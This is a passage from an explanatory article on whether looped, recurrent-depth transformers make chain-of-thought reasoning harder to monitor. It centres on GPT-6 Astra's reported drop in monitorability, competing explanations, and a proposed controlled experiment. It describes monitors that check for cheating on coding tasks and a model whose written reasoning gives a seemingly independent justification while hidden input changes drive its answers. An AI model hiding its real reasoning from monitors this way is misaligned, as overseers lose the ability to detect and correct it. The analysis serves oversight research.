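The looped model, Nanbeige, has the highest average, and it came first or second when the researchers asked the models to leave the deciding factor out. Its lead in the average comes largely from Science and from Safety, where it scored 73.2% and no other model exceeded 58.0%. On Logic, it trailed GLM-4.7-Flash, 77.0% to 93.7%.

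The comparison gives no sign that looped models do systematically worse. It can't show that looping is harmless, because the seven models also differ in training data, later training and ability, and Nanbeige might have scored even higher without its second loop. Nanbeige is also a mild case of looping, since the larger Ouro model normally uses four loops, which give it an effective depth of 192 layers.

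### The debate about GPT-6 Astra

The question became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial" and gives the details.

In OpenAI's tests, a monitor tries to determine what a hint changed, which steps the model took, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. Under ordinary conditions, most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It remained in two tests where a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent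 justification. However, Astra's actions and final answers were more informative to a monitor than its predecessor's.

About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Fortune (2026) wrote that the report alarmed safety researchers, and that OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, noted in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and hidden reasoning* (2026) that the report had not been officially confirmed, though he thought it very likely to be right. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't settle whether Astra uses recurrent depth because, as Raschka notes, it would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

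The rival explanation is that Astra is more capable. A more capable model can do more before it writes anything, and it makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in the text. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when it wasn't allowed to reason in writing, even on tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could manage this way had grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they would take a person.

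Pachocki supported this view in a post that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces. He wrote that monitorability was getting worse for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that it is "quite confident" architecture doesn't account for the change in controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. This doesn't rule out an effect of architecture on how much Astra can do without writing.

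OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is consistent with both explanations. It reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that "some architectural changes" also improve this ability. It concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong link between a base model's prediction accuracy and the finished model's ability to reason without written steps, and adds that changes such as looping can increase this ability further.

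The two explanations also overlap. In a shorter note on Astra, Raschka argues that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before the next token, just as making the model larger would. By this argument, 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 separate layers run once.

Even an increase in depth "within a factor of two" might have a sizeable effect, however. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing. If that held exactly, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six. But the estimate is uncertain, repeated layers probably add less than new ones, and Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, not Astra's predecessor.

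Developers can also increase the number of loops more easily than ordinary depth. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the same post, worried that OpenAI may be using few loops for now and could add more with little or no retraining. According to the post, this is less worrying because larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops, and extra loops don't always help.

Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The main sign in Astra was shorter reasoning, while Ouro's reasoning stayed about the same length or grew when it had more loops. Astra's final answers also became more informative, while those of the smaller Ouro model became less informative. If Astra is looped, these differences may only reflect that Ouro never trained with the extra loops. A better test would be to train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, until they performed equally well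 without written reasoning, and then compare the reasoning they wrote. If the looped model's reasoning were still less informative, greater capability couldn't be the reason.
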